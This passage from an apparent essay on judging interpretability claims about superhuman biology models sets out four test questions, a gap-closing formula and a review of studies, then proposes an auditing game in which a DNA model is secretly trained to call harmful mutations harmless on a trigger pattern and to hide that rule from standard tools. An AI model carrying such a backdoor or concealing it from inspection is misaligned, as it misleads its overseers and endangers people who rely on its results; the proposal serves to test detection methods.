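A fair test must start with a model that beats experts on the same cases, with both scored against answers that do not come from the experts. The networks that predict sex from retinal photographs meet this condition, since doctors did no better than chance before they were trained on the task. Analysts would then write down their claims before anyone tests them.

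| Question | A pass | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Is the finding new? | The claim appears in no database or textbook | The analysts recover only known concepts |
| Does the model use it? | Removing it changes predictions as the claim implies, and far more than an equally large random change | Random changes have as much effect |
| Is it true? | Outside laboratories or an independent cohort confirm more of the claims than they do for a simpler method | The simpler method does as well |
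| Can people use it? | Experts who learn it close much of the gap between themselves and the model | They do no better than experts who practised on labelled examples |

The size of the last effect is easy to express as

share of the gap closed = (experts after − experts before) / (model − experts before).

If experts improve from an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80 and the model scores 0.90, they have closed half the gap. Meeting Filan's challenge would require closing all of it. Half might be a more realistic target, provided the researchers set it in advance.

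No biological study has a satisfactory answer to all four questions. Delavari and colleagues came close on the last two, but they had no comparison group for their doctors. The Alzheimer's study proposed a new link between fragment length and disease, but tested it on only 25 people. These attempts are incomplete and should not count as failures. A failure would be a well-funded project that applied several methods to a clearly superhuman model and produced claims no better than those from a simple statistical analysis.

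Passing all four questions would still leave deception untested. Researchers could test for it by adapting an "auditing game" that Hubinger describes. One team would secretly train a DNA model to call harmful mutations harmless whenever a certain pattern of letters appears nearby. It would also train the model to keep signs of this rule out of the features that standard tools detect. A second team would then have to find the rule with access to the model's internals but not its errors. The organisers should include some models with no planted rule to guard against lucky guesses.
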